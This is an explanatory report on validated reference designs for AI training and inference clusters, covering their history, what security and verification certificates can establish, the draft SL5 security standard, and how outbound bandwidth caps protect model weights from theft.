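# Validated reference designs for AI training and inference infrastructure

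## What a validated reference design is

A validated reference design is a detailed plan for a computing system that someone has built and tested as a whole. For a cluster of AI servers, the plan specifies the hardware parts, the settings, and the versions of software and firmware (the low-level software stored inside each device). It also lists the changes a customer can make without losing support. "Reference architecture" is a broader term for any document that describes how the parts of a system fit together, even if nobody has built the system. The design owner is the organization that publishes a design and decides when it changes.

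Vendors use these designs mainly to back promises about support and performance. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, as Guo and Tomlinson note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A reference design seems a natural place to attach such a standard because it already fixes every part and version, but it is much less clear whether a validation method developed around support contracts can justify a security or regulatory claim.

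### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of servers that can work on one job as if they were a single machine. The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA and AMD sell or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the chip because ordinary server memory cannot supply data to the chip fast enough. Each server is called a node and commonly holds eight accelerators. Several nodes share a rack.

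The networks that join accelerators are called fabrics. Within a node, and in some systems across a whole rack, accelerators exchange data over a short, very fast link such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Between racks they use InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or specially tuned Ethernet. Both let one machine write directly into another's memory without involving its main processor. Network engineers call traffic between accelerators east-west and traffic in and out of the cluster north-south, and the two usually run over separate network cards.

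Storage has three layers: local drives in each node for data it needs immediately, a shared file system that serves many nodes in parallel, and a cheaper object store for raw material such as video and documents. Every server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server or replace its firmware, even when the server is off. An attacker who takes over the controller can do much the same.

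The software forms a stack on top of the firmware. The accelerator's drivers and toolkit (CUDA for NVIDIA chips, ROCm for AMD chips) sit above the operating system. A collective library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, moves and combines data across many accelerators. For training, developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch. For inference, the use of a finished model, an inference server loads the model and answers requests. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to nodes. Each layer works only with certain versions of its neighbours, so a cluster can fail even if all its parts are good. A design therefore has to specify versions as well as hardware.

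Training and inference load this equipment differently. In training, each accelerator repeatedly processes its share of the data and then combines its results with the others', which sends bursts of traffic across the fabric. The job reads data in large batches and regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed node can halt a run lasting several weeks, in clusters where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Inference handles many separate requests at once, which cause many small reads. To produce each token (a word or part of one), an accelerator often has to load the model's parameters and its stored record of the preceding text, so memory size and speed become the limit. Inference also opens the cluster to requests from outside. A buyer can therefore infer little about how a system will handle one kind of work from good test results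 for the other.

### Four degrees of prescription

Documents that go by the name "reference architecture" differ greatly in how much they leave to the builder.

The loosest kind of reference design is a descriptive architecture, which names the functions a cluster needs without specifying the parts. NIST's draft, for example, divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management. An engineer could map almost any working cluster onto those zones.

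A list of certified components narrows the choice of parts but does not specify how to build a cluster from them. NVIDIA, for example, lists servers from Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers, with the GPUs it has certified in each and, for many of them, the network cards it tested. According to its description of the programme, NVIDIA tests data-centre servers singly and in pairs. Some entries are for inference only and define no east-west network. A buyer could fill a hall with those inference-only servers and still have no network fabric for training a large model.

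A tested design with recommended parts comes next. NVIDIA's Enterprise Reference Architectures cover clusters of 4 to 32 nodes for a single organisation. For servers with B300 chips, for example, NVIDIA's *Hardware Infrastructure* recommends a node with two CPUs, eight GPUs and nine network adapters. Cisco, Dell, Lenovo and others validate these designs in NVIDIA's *Validated Full Stack AI Factories* programme and sell their own versions. An NVIDIA review board then endorses a version for infrastructure, networking logic, software or some combination of these, so a buyer needs to ask which categories an endorsement covers.

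The strictest form of validated reference design is a product defined by its bill of materials, the list of every hardware part and software version the design requires. NVIDIA describes its DGX SuperPOD this way. The SuperPOD grows in fixed blocks of 72 servers, called scalable units, and NVIDIA leads the installation. Customers may later rearrange it, for instance to rent it out to several tenants, but at their own risk. NVIDIA then still supports the individual components, but not that use of the cluster as a product.

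The more of a design its owner specifies, the more useful a single test result is. Engineers can't test a diagram of four zones because it includes no equipment to turn on. If a hundred sites install the same bill of materials in the same way, a fault that engineers find at one site probably exists at the others, and the same fix will probably work there. In the strict sense, only tested designs and products are validated reference designs, and a tested design qualifies only for buyers who follow its recommendations.

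### Validation, conformance and certification

Sales literature often uses these words interchangeably, although they refer to different activities.

Validation means building the design and testing whether it does a stated job. The result applies only to that design and that job. Conformance means that a particular cluster matches the design document, which an inspector checks by comparing parts, versions and settings. Certification is a certifier's statement that a design or cluster meets a set of requirements, and its value depends on those requirements and how well they were checked. A permitted deviation is a departure from the design that the design's owner allows without loss of support or certification.

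A cluster can conform to a validated design that nobody has tested for the owner's intended use. Cisco (2026), for example, describes a cluster it built in Atlanta that answers questions using a company's documents, so it only does inference. Each GPU server contains four fast network cards for east-west traffic between GPUs. Cisco's bill of materials lists those cards as "present, not validated", because this build did not need an east-west network.

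Suppose a buyer copies the Atlanta cluster part for part, and an inspector checks the copy against the bill of materials and correctly reports that it conforms. The buyer then trains a model across two of the GPU servers, and all the traffic between them crosses cards that Cisco installed but never validated. Neither Cisco nor the inspector has said anything false, but the buyer has mistaken "conforms to a validated design" for "validated for training". A certifier would invite this mistake by putting the first phrase on a certificate without naming the use for which the design was validated.

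The same build has a similar problem with security. Its bill of materials includes a firewall for the edge of the cluster, which Cisco had mounted in the rack but not yet configured. Cisco says that the build is "not a fully hardened production deployment" and that it had not yet run the tests meant to show that forbidden connections fail. An exact copy would therefore include a firewall that filters nothing. This gap is the more dangerous of the two because a training network that does not work is obvious on the first day, while an unconfigured firewall causes no visible trouble until somebody gets in.

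Vendors may also support configurations that nobody has tested as a whole. FlexPod, for example, is a data-centre design that combines Cisco servers and switches with NetApp storage. Each published FlexPod design is one possible configuration, which the two companies have tested from end to end. NetApp's *Supported versus validated FlexPod configurations* explains that customers who depart from a published design keep full support as long as they follow FlexPod's general rules and every component appears on both companies' compatibility lists. The rules in NetApp's *FlexPod Datacenter Technical Specifications* are mostly minimums, such as two matching switches and a pair of storage controllers, so many supported FlexPods must be combinations that nobody has tested as a whole. This is reasonable for a promise of support, since the vendors can repair what breaks, but less suitable for a promise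 of security, because a repair cannot undo the theft of a model.

### Where validated designs came from

The practice is older than AI clusters. In February 2000, Microsoft announced a programme for Windows 2000 Datacenter Server, an operating system for machines with up to 32 processors (Microsoft, 2000). Rival Unix vendors typically supplied the hardware and software together. Windows ran on machines from many manufacturers, with storage and drivers from others, so when a system crashed, each supplier could blame another's part. Microsoft called this "finger-pointing" and offered customers a single point of contact, with a joint support team from Microsoft and the server's manufacturer.

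To make that offer safe for the companies behind it, Microsoft restricted what customers could buy. Only approved manufacturers could sell the system. They had to stress-test each complete server for 30 days, and retest it for seven days after any change to the hardware or the core of the operating system. A later Microsoft support article, *The Datacenter Program and Windows 2000 Datacenter Server Product*, puts the initial test at 14 days and describes several practices that a designer of AI clusters would recognise. Each server came with a file recording its tested configuration, including firmware revisions, and a tool that reported any difference from it. In an early example of a permitted deviation, customers could change the disks or storage array behind a certified adapter on a standalone server without a retest. Manufacturers also had to keep laboratories in which they could reproduce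 every certified system.

With a fixed configuration, support engineers can build the same machine as the customer's in those laboratories and reproduce the fault. Otherwise, they have to work out over the telephone what the customer owns before they can look for the fault, and they may never manage to recreate it.

The rules also caused delays. By 2003 a component change required a 14-day test, and Unisys, one of the manufacturers, could need 30 to 45 days to deliver a minor change requested by a customer, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Datacenter Program Overhauled* (2003). Microsoft responded with a one-day test for minor component changes. The single point of contact could also delay support. Manufacturers' engineers sometimes held on to a problem for days or weeks because they were convinced they were about to solve it, so Microsoft had to add time limits after which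 serious cases went to its own staff.

In November 2009 the approach spread from single servers to whole racks when Cisco, the storage company EMC and the software company VMware launched Vblock (Cisco, 2009). Vblock was a family of pre-tested packages of servers, switches, storage and virtualisation software, which lets one physical server run many virtual ones. The companies sized each package by the number of virtual machines it could run, and again promised one point of contact and joint laboratories for recreating customers' problems. They said buyers would no longer have to choose between the best individual products and a supplier responsible for the whole system.

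VCE, the joint company behind Vblock, then published a regular list of the software and firmware versions that it had tested together. One of its test engineers explains in Dell's *Testing and Validation* why it tested them together. After an upgrade to a single switch, a component test checks whether the switch still accepts connections and passes traffic. Adding a second switch, the servers, the storage and a realistic load makes the test much harder to run, but brings it much closer to what the customer will experience.

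Coleman's *The VCE Certification Matrix*, a 2012 article written from inside the company and plainly meant to promote it, gives some figures for the work involved. A Vblock had close to 300 parts, and each major release took more than 2,000 hours of testing. VCE's support staff trained on a release before customers received it. New versions from the component makers took about 60 days to reach the list. Coleman presents the delay as a benefit, citing a VMware software update that VCE's testers found could crash servers through a faulty driver. Customers elsewhere who had installed the update immediately had already run into the problem. But the delay also leaves security holes open for about 60 days after a new version fixes them.

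Current AI designs keep much of this arrangement. NVIDIA calls the SuperPOD a physical twin of its own main research system and says it tests its software and support on that architecture first, much as Microsoft's partners did in their laboratories.

Vendors have always made different promises about their validated designs. Microsoft required its partners to guarantee 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year. Cisco (2014) opened a FlexPod design guide by offering its validated designs "as is", with all faults, and disclaiming warranties. The Vblock partners said in 2009 that their packages would comply with ISO 27001, but equipment alone cannot comply with that standard because it governs how an organisation manages its information security, including its staff and procedures.

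## Deciding what a certificate should establish

The parts that a reference design has to fix depend on what the certificate will claim. For example, a security certificate has to cover the management controllers, because they give an attacker a way into every server, but a certificate for training speed can ignore them because they have almost no effect on it. Whoever drafts the certificate should write the claim first, then ask which parts, versions and settings could make it false, because those are the only ones the design has to fix.

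### Four possible claims

Buyers and tenants want to know that a cluster will perform as promised. A certificate that establishes this has to cover anything that can slow a job down, including the accelerators and their memory, the layout of the fabric, the speed of the storage, the versions of the drivers and collective library, and the cooling, since accelerators slow down when they overheat. It also has to name a workload and a cluster size, because a good result on 32 nodes is poor evidence about 3,000. It doesn't have to cover who holds the administrators' passwords, what the firewall blocks or who works in the building.

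A promise of support protects the operator from a long outage, on conditions that spare the vendor from diagnosing equipment it has never seen. The design must specify which parts and versions the operator may combine, and the operator must keep an accurate record of what it has installed. Layout, size and use can vary widely, as they do under FlexPod's general rules. A supported system can still have frequent faults, because the promise concerns what the vendor does after a fault occurs.

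A claim to resist attack means little unless it specifies the kind of attacker. RAND, a US research institute, grades the defences of AI developers from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers they should withstand. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), researchers who helped define the scale explain that SL2 stops professional but opportunistic attackers, though not criminal syndicates or insiders. SL5 defences should hold against the most capable states. According to the essay, no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined attack by such a state. If so, an SL5 certificate for a frontier cluster would be false, however carefully the builder had followed the design.

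AI developers want a security certificate to protect their models, and governments want one because a stolen model could harm more than its owner. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe three kinds of attack that defenders neglect. Each constrains parts that a performance engineer would hardly notice:

- Attackers can infer secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions, so the design has to specify power supplies and shielding.
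- They can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, so it has to specify who supplies these.
- Once inside, they can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) over the main network or the management network, so it has to control every outgoing link.

The size of the weights helps the defender here. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave.

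The design can leave open the speed, the size and, in principle, the choice of chip maker. But a parts list cannot specify everything that a security claim depends on. NIST's draft on AI data centres covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A certificate based on that draft alone would therefore not cover threats from staff, such as a bribed technician.

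Governments might also want an outside party to be able to check what a cluster is used for. Parties to an agreement on AI would need this, and export regulators might too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on exports to whole countries. For such checks to work, the design has to account for every chip and every route by which data could enter or leave unnoticed.

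How much else a reference design has to specify depends on the method of checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitoring device on the link between the data centre and the outside world, which would leave the design of the cluster's interior largely unrestricted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a stricter constraint on the network. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates that accelerators exchange during training. An inspector could then confirm that the chips can't efficiently take part in a large training run without reading the operator's code.

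Security and outside checking depend on many of the same parts. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware about what it has loaded, can show a third party that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates, as the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. But monitoring can also help an attacker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that an eavesdropper can extract data from a GPU's power readings taken 1,000 times a second, even when the chip encrypts its work, while aggregated readings do not carry the same danger. A certificate that covers both security and outside checking therefore has to specify how often the power meters record, a detail that would be irrelevant to a claim about performance or support.

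| Claim | Who wants it | What the design must fix | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster performs as promised | Buyers and tenants | Accelerators, fabric, storage, cooling, driver and library versions, for a named workload and size | Access rules, staff, most security settings |
| The vendor will support it | Operators and vendors | Permitted combinations of parts and versions; records of what the operator has installed | Layout, size and use, within general rules |
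| It resists a named class of attacker | AI developers and governments | Firmware, management controllers, outgoing links, shielding, suppliers, physical and staff access | Speed, size and, in principle, chip maker |
| An outside party can check its use | Parties to an agreement, export regulators | Number of chips, every route in and out, monitoring equipment and its settings | Much of the interior, if the monitoring sits at the boundary |

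Vendors' current designs mostly specify what matters for performance and support. Cisco's Atlanta build, for example, includes a firewall but leaves it unconfigured. To base a security certificate on such a design, a drafter would have to add requirements and perhaps relax some of the existing ones.

### Certifying by design, by controls or by outcome

A certifier can require an exact design, a set of controls, or a set of test results.

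Certification by design requires operators to build one specified design exactly. Its advantage is that experts can examine a single design far more thoroughly than they could examine every cluster. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design of this kind. The system is divided into partitions connected by data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction), and its most critical components are checked by mathematical proof. Few operators would have the resources to repeat that analysis for each new building, but if they all build the same design, inspectors only have to check that each copy matches it.

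RAND's design also restricts its users. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that changes its training code every day could hardly use it.

Exact copying has other weaknesses. A mistake in the design reappears at every site, and an attacker can build a replica and practise on it in private. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for monitoring AI clusters, acknowledges the replica problem but argues that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of defence at once. That offers some reassurance if the layers are independent. The same draft describes a harder problem for inspectors. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon, without adding circuitry or changing its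 layout. The change would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope. Such a chip would have the right part number and match the bill of materials.

Certification by controls sets requirements and leaves open how to meet them. It can apply to clusters that already exist, and it can remain valid when the chips change. It also covers staff vetting, incident response and other matters outside a bill of materials. Governments already know how to use this approach. Federal contractors, for instance, have to implement NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53.

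Controls that let operators choose how to comply are adaptable, but they make the certificate harder to interpret. Suppose a control requires the operator to isolate the management network. One site installs separate switches, while another divides a shared switch using software. Both might pass, but at the second site, an attacker who takes over the shared switch can reach the management controllers. The controls may also have been written for a different kind of system. The Foundation for American Innovation found this mismatch when it compared existing standards with AI clusters in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

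Certification by outcome requires a cluster to pass specified tests. This is the best method for certifying performance. A buyer who needs a model trained in a month doesn't care which switch the builder chose, and a cluster that runs too slowly will fail the test regardless of its paperwork. Testers can also find faults that neither the designer nor whoever wrote the controls anticipated.

Security is much harder to test in this way. The IFP essay proposes that US agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception of staff and software flaws unknown to the vendors. A successful attack would prove that a defence had failed, but an unsuccessful one would show only that one team did not find a way in during the time it had. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* quotes a review of arms-control research which found "no accepted method for proving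 the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". More intrusive checks would help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scheme's designers consider that level infeasible for now.

A security certificate probably needs all three methods. Experts can analyse a fixed design for the parts where a small change could be disastrous, such as outgoing links and firmware. Controls can govern the staff and daily operations, and attack tests can look for mistakes in both the design and the operations. All three methods together are still not enough for a claim about use, because an operator can start a forbidden job the day after the inspector leaves. The outside party needs continuing evidence,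 and the certificate can at most establish that the equipment producing it works.

### Uses in procurement, export and insurance

IAPS researchers found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. Drawing on interviews and advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, they recommend that NIST develop one in phases, together with industry and the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The standard would begin with current best practice and later add defences against sophisticated states. That order is sensible because some of the advanced defences still need research. The researchers also want work to start soon, because security costs less when builders include it from the outset.

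One argument for government action is that a breach at one company also harms national security and other companies, so each company is likely to spend too little on security. With a standard, governments could set security requirements for what they buy and what they allow companies to export. Companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

Procurement is the most likely route to a binding requirement. NIST's draft, written in response to the AI Action Plan, is voluntary for private companies. NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September 2026. Wiley Rein expects that the final version could enter federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. If it does, the government would probably base certification on controls, because the draft recommends safeguards and doesn't prescribe parts.

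The US Commerce Department already runs a programme to promote exports of complete AI systems, as Executive Order 14320 directed. In April 2026 it invited groups of companies to propose packages, each of which had to cover hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). By July, companies had submitted 78 applications to the programme (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026).

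The department chose the first 33 groups in November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). US diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for single deals without offering all the layers.

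Selection for the AI exports programme falls far short of certification. Applicants had to describe their security measures and name the American or comparable standards those measures would meet, but they were not required to submit a bill of materials or test results. Officials consider alignment with NIST's frameworks as one factor in judging the national interest, and they use no fixed scoring formula. They do not guarantee the companies they choose an export licence, finance or insurance. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, and not merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A security requirement with independent checks would be one way to make government approval change what companies sell. A validated design could reduce the work of applying that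 requirement, since officials could examine a package once and then confirm that each export matched it.

A certificate might help an insurer set a price, but it would not create more capital to pay claims. Individual sites can be worth $10 billion to $30 billion, which strains the insurance market's capacity. ENR, a construction trade magazine, quotes an estimate by Patricia Kwan of S&P Global Ratings that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of the value of a large data-centre campus. Identical clusters could add to the strain, because an insurer that covers twenty copies of one design could receive twenty claims in a week from a single firmware flaw.

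### Uniform clusters and international agreements

Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on AI have several reasons to want uniform clusters. One of their main ideas is to re-run a sample of the work an operator has declared and compare the results. Small numerical differences arise between chips and software versions, so comparison would be easier if the inspectors' cluster matched the operator's. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) observed that standardised hardware makes technical results easier to reproduce and could therefore help auditors.

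Baker and colleagues also propose estimating how much power a declared job should use and comparing the estimate with the meter reading. A large discrepancy could reveal undeclared work. The estimate depends on the cluster's specifications, so inspectors could calibrate it once for a standard design instead of once per site. A standard design would also simplify physical inspection. Harack and colleagues argue that established methods from nuclear arms control could prove that a building matches its design and contains the expected hardware and connections. Inspectors would return when the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment, and sometimes at random.

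No published proposal appears to require uniform clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight detailed proposals into categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, and five include limits on connection speed. Only one would gather chips into monitored facilities, and no category covers a common cluster design.

One likely reason is time, since states that reached an agreement in a crisis would have to monitor the clusters they already had, and replacing those could take years. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore requires monitoring equipment that operators can add to existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1 per cent. The draft's reference architecture is for the monitoring equipment, not the cluster. In *AI Verification is needed for the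 US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes an early pilot of this approach, in which the firm is attaching network taps to one rack of NVIDIA H200s so that it can recompute the rack's work.

A standard monitor is probably more achievable than a standard cluster, since rival states would only have to agree on a small amount of simple equipment. Neither would reveal a data centre that a state had never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

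## Turning security requirements into a design

A builder cannot work out which switch to buy, or how to configure it, from a claim that a cluster can resist a named class of attacker. Somebody has to break the claim into requirements, then tie each requirement to a part, a setting and a test. Several groups published requirements or outline designs for AI data centres in 2026, but none is detailed enough to order equipment from.

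### What existing standards lack

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) examined widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001. It looked for assumptions that fail in a data centre that has one owner and one tenant and is used to train frontier models. Many existing controls still apply there, but none of these standards was written with AI training in mind.

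Most of the gaps arise because a cluster works differently from an office network. Office networks have firewalls at the edge and between their parts to inspect passing traffic. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators inside the fabric, which has no such inspection points, and there may be too much of it for ordinary monitoring tools. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but the standards do too little to control who can access or alter it. Intrusions are also harder to contain, because disconnecting part of a cluster may halt a training run, while an office can disconnect a suspicious machine with little disruption.

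FAI also found gaps in the protection of management controllers, in the vetting of firmware from a small number of vendors, and in rules on electromagnetic emissions, which rarely apply outside classified sites. It recommends an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls. The drafter would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where a cluster needs something different. Without an overlay, operators either treat the cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls. Certifiers then have no agreed list to check them against.

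NIST's July 2026 draft does not provide that list. Guo and Tomlinson describe fourteen threats and challenges, many of which belong to one of their four zones. In the access zone, where outside requests arrive, an attacker can query a model enough times to train an imitation of it. In the management zone, an attacker who takes over the management controllers can replace firmware. In the computing zone, an accelerator that fails to clear its memory between jobs can expose one tenant's data to the next.

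The draft lists hardware tampering and disloyal staff as threats, although both fall outside the computing environment it covers. Its remedies are general, such as stricter authentication and human approval for important actions. It notes only that some high-security sites can limit the rate of outbound traffic at their gateways. It doesn't suggest a rate or a method, so an inspector would have nothing to check a cluster against on that point. A certifier can't use the draft yet, which is understandable because NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines.

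NIST does not appear to have published a revised version since comments closed on 25 September, but it has started work on a related problem. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026), the agency plans to update its guidance on responding to security incidents to cover AI models and the infrastructure they run on. FAI had asked for something similar, a common vocabulary for events such as model theft or the sabotage of a training run.

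### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed requirements so far are in version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, where SL5 stands for Security Level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The standard defines the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on a state's existing infrastructure. It is intended mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research.

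The standard is an overlay, as FAI recommended, which reproduces NIST's text for 43 controls and adds guidance or specific values. For version 0.1, the Task Force chose only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It intends later versions to build on the US Defense Department's baseline for secret data in the cloud. A cluster could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5.

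The standard divides a developer's systems into two parts. The larger part, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, although it can link several sites through encrypted lines. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training and inference. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly. Staff must carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives.

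The facility rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that handle their most sensitive information. All SL5 equipment sits in a "Red Zone" with an unbroken enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Only those with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and even they must not be alone. Racks that process protected models need metal enclosures that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The company's security chief may approve the facility, and the Task Force asks whether such self-approval provides meaningful assurance.

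Developers would not have to work this way immediately, but the Task Force wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the effort, gives a range of three to six months. It also says that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so even the Task Force's timetable might be too slow.

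Six months is realistic only if the building and the chips already meet the standard, which is why version 0.1 concentrates on them. Even if the work finishes on time, an attacker could have altered the cluster's firmware before a late switch, because the cluster may have spent years in ordinary use with outside connections and less carefully vetted staff. A certificate issued on activation would therefore require a fresh inspection of the equipment, and probably new firmware throughout.

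### How a slow link protects a large model

The outbound bandwidth limit is the most distinctive requirement in the SL5 draft, and the easiest to express as a number. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how fast data can leave. The cap is high enough to let a model's answers out, but low enough that stealing its much larger weights would take unreasonably long, even if nobody noticed the theft. The draft has each developer choose the rate based on the size of its model and the attacker it expects.

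A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. At one megabit per second, moving them would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

An attacker doesn't need a perfect copy, though. Engineers routinely compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which loses some quality. An attacker who controls machines in the enclave could make a 4-bit copy, a quarter of the size, before sending anything out.

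| Copy that leaves the enclave | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 0.1 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (16 bits per parameter) | 1.9 days | 185 days | About 5 years |
| 0.5 terabytes (4 bits per parameter) | 11 hours | 46 days | About 15 months |

A cap of one megabit per second fails against an attacker who compresses the model and is willing to spend years extracting it, even though the cap looks safe against the full file. Protecting the 4-bit copy for two years would require a cap of about 63 kilobits per second. That still allows roughly 1,300 words of plain text per second, enough for a research group but not for a popular chatbot. The calculation assumes a single exit. If two enclaves hold the same model and an attacker controls both, the attacker can extract a different half from each, which halves the time.

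Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. They suggest keeping the outputs small, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. The limit offers almost no protection for other secrets. A 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 13 seconds to leave at 63 kilobits per second. In July 2026, RAND extended its security levels to cover "algorithmic insights" of this kind and identified 44 ways to attack them. A certificate based on the bandwidth limit should therefore specify that it protects the weights, not the developer's research in general.

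### RAND's inference design and the missing SL3 standard

An overlay restricts a general-purpose cluster, whereas RAND's secure inference data centre, described in August 2026, is designed for the single task of running a finished model and includes only what that task requires. RAND works from the overall concept down to the circuits, and applies mathematical proofs to critical components and to the rules by which partitions exchange data.

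Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a colleague, arrived at something similar five months earlier in their presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps that a generic data centre performs, cut every step and feature it could do without, and then defined how the remaining parts had to behave. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on physical deliveries. Users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside", which directly challenges the overlay approach. They are probably right about inference, since every unnecessary feature gives an attacker another way in, but probably wrong about training, where the software keeps changing.

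RAND's plan comes closest to a full design for SL5, but it is not yet a validated reference design. RAND says builders could construct such a data centre today with proven technologies, and it recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. Until someone has built and tested a prototype, operators have no fixed list of parts to copy.

Developers have less guidance for the security level at which they work now. RAND introduced the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier AI companies are broadly at SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not better-resourced attackers. RAND does not appear to have published a separate SL3 standard, and it calls its 2026 framework for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Existing clusters might be able to earn an SL3 certificate, but a certifier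 would have to write the requirements itself. It could borrow the SL5 measures that don't require a new building or chip, such as signed code and a cap on outbound traffic.

### From a requirement to a part, a setting and a test

The table below lists three requirements from the SL5 draft and what a reference design would have to specify for each. The requirements and an outline of the third test come from the draft. The other details, including the cap of 63 kilobits per second from the example above, are illustrative.

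| Requirement | Part | Setting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cannot leave an enclave in a useful time | A hardware rate limiter on the only outbound link | 63 kilobits per second, which nobody can change over the network | From a server inside, send dummy data for a day by every possible route. No more than about 0.7 gigabytes should arrive outside |
| Two encryptors from different suppliers protect each link between sites | Two named models, both validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption equipment | In series, with separate keys, and blocking all traffic on failure | Disable each encryptor in turn. The link should stop, and no readable data should reach the outside cable |
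| A server cannot read its accelerators' protected memory | An accelerator that controls access to its own memory | Access closed before the accelerator decrypts any data, with no override from the server | With full administrator rights on the server, try to read a known pattern from the accelerator and to load unsigned firmware |

The difficult part of the bandwidth limit is ensuring that the limited link is "the only outbound link". The rate limiter is a simple device, but the design has to account for every cable that crosses the boundary, including those for server management, power meters and building alarms. The Task Force has not decided whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. That choice determines how many cables need checking, so a reference design can't postpone it. The design also has to say how often to repeat the test. NIST's control calls for regular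 exfiltration tests but leaves their frequency to the operator, and the SL5 draft doesn't set one either.

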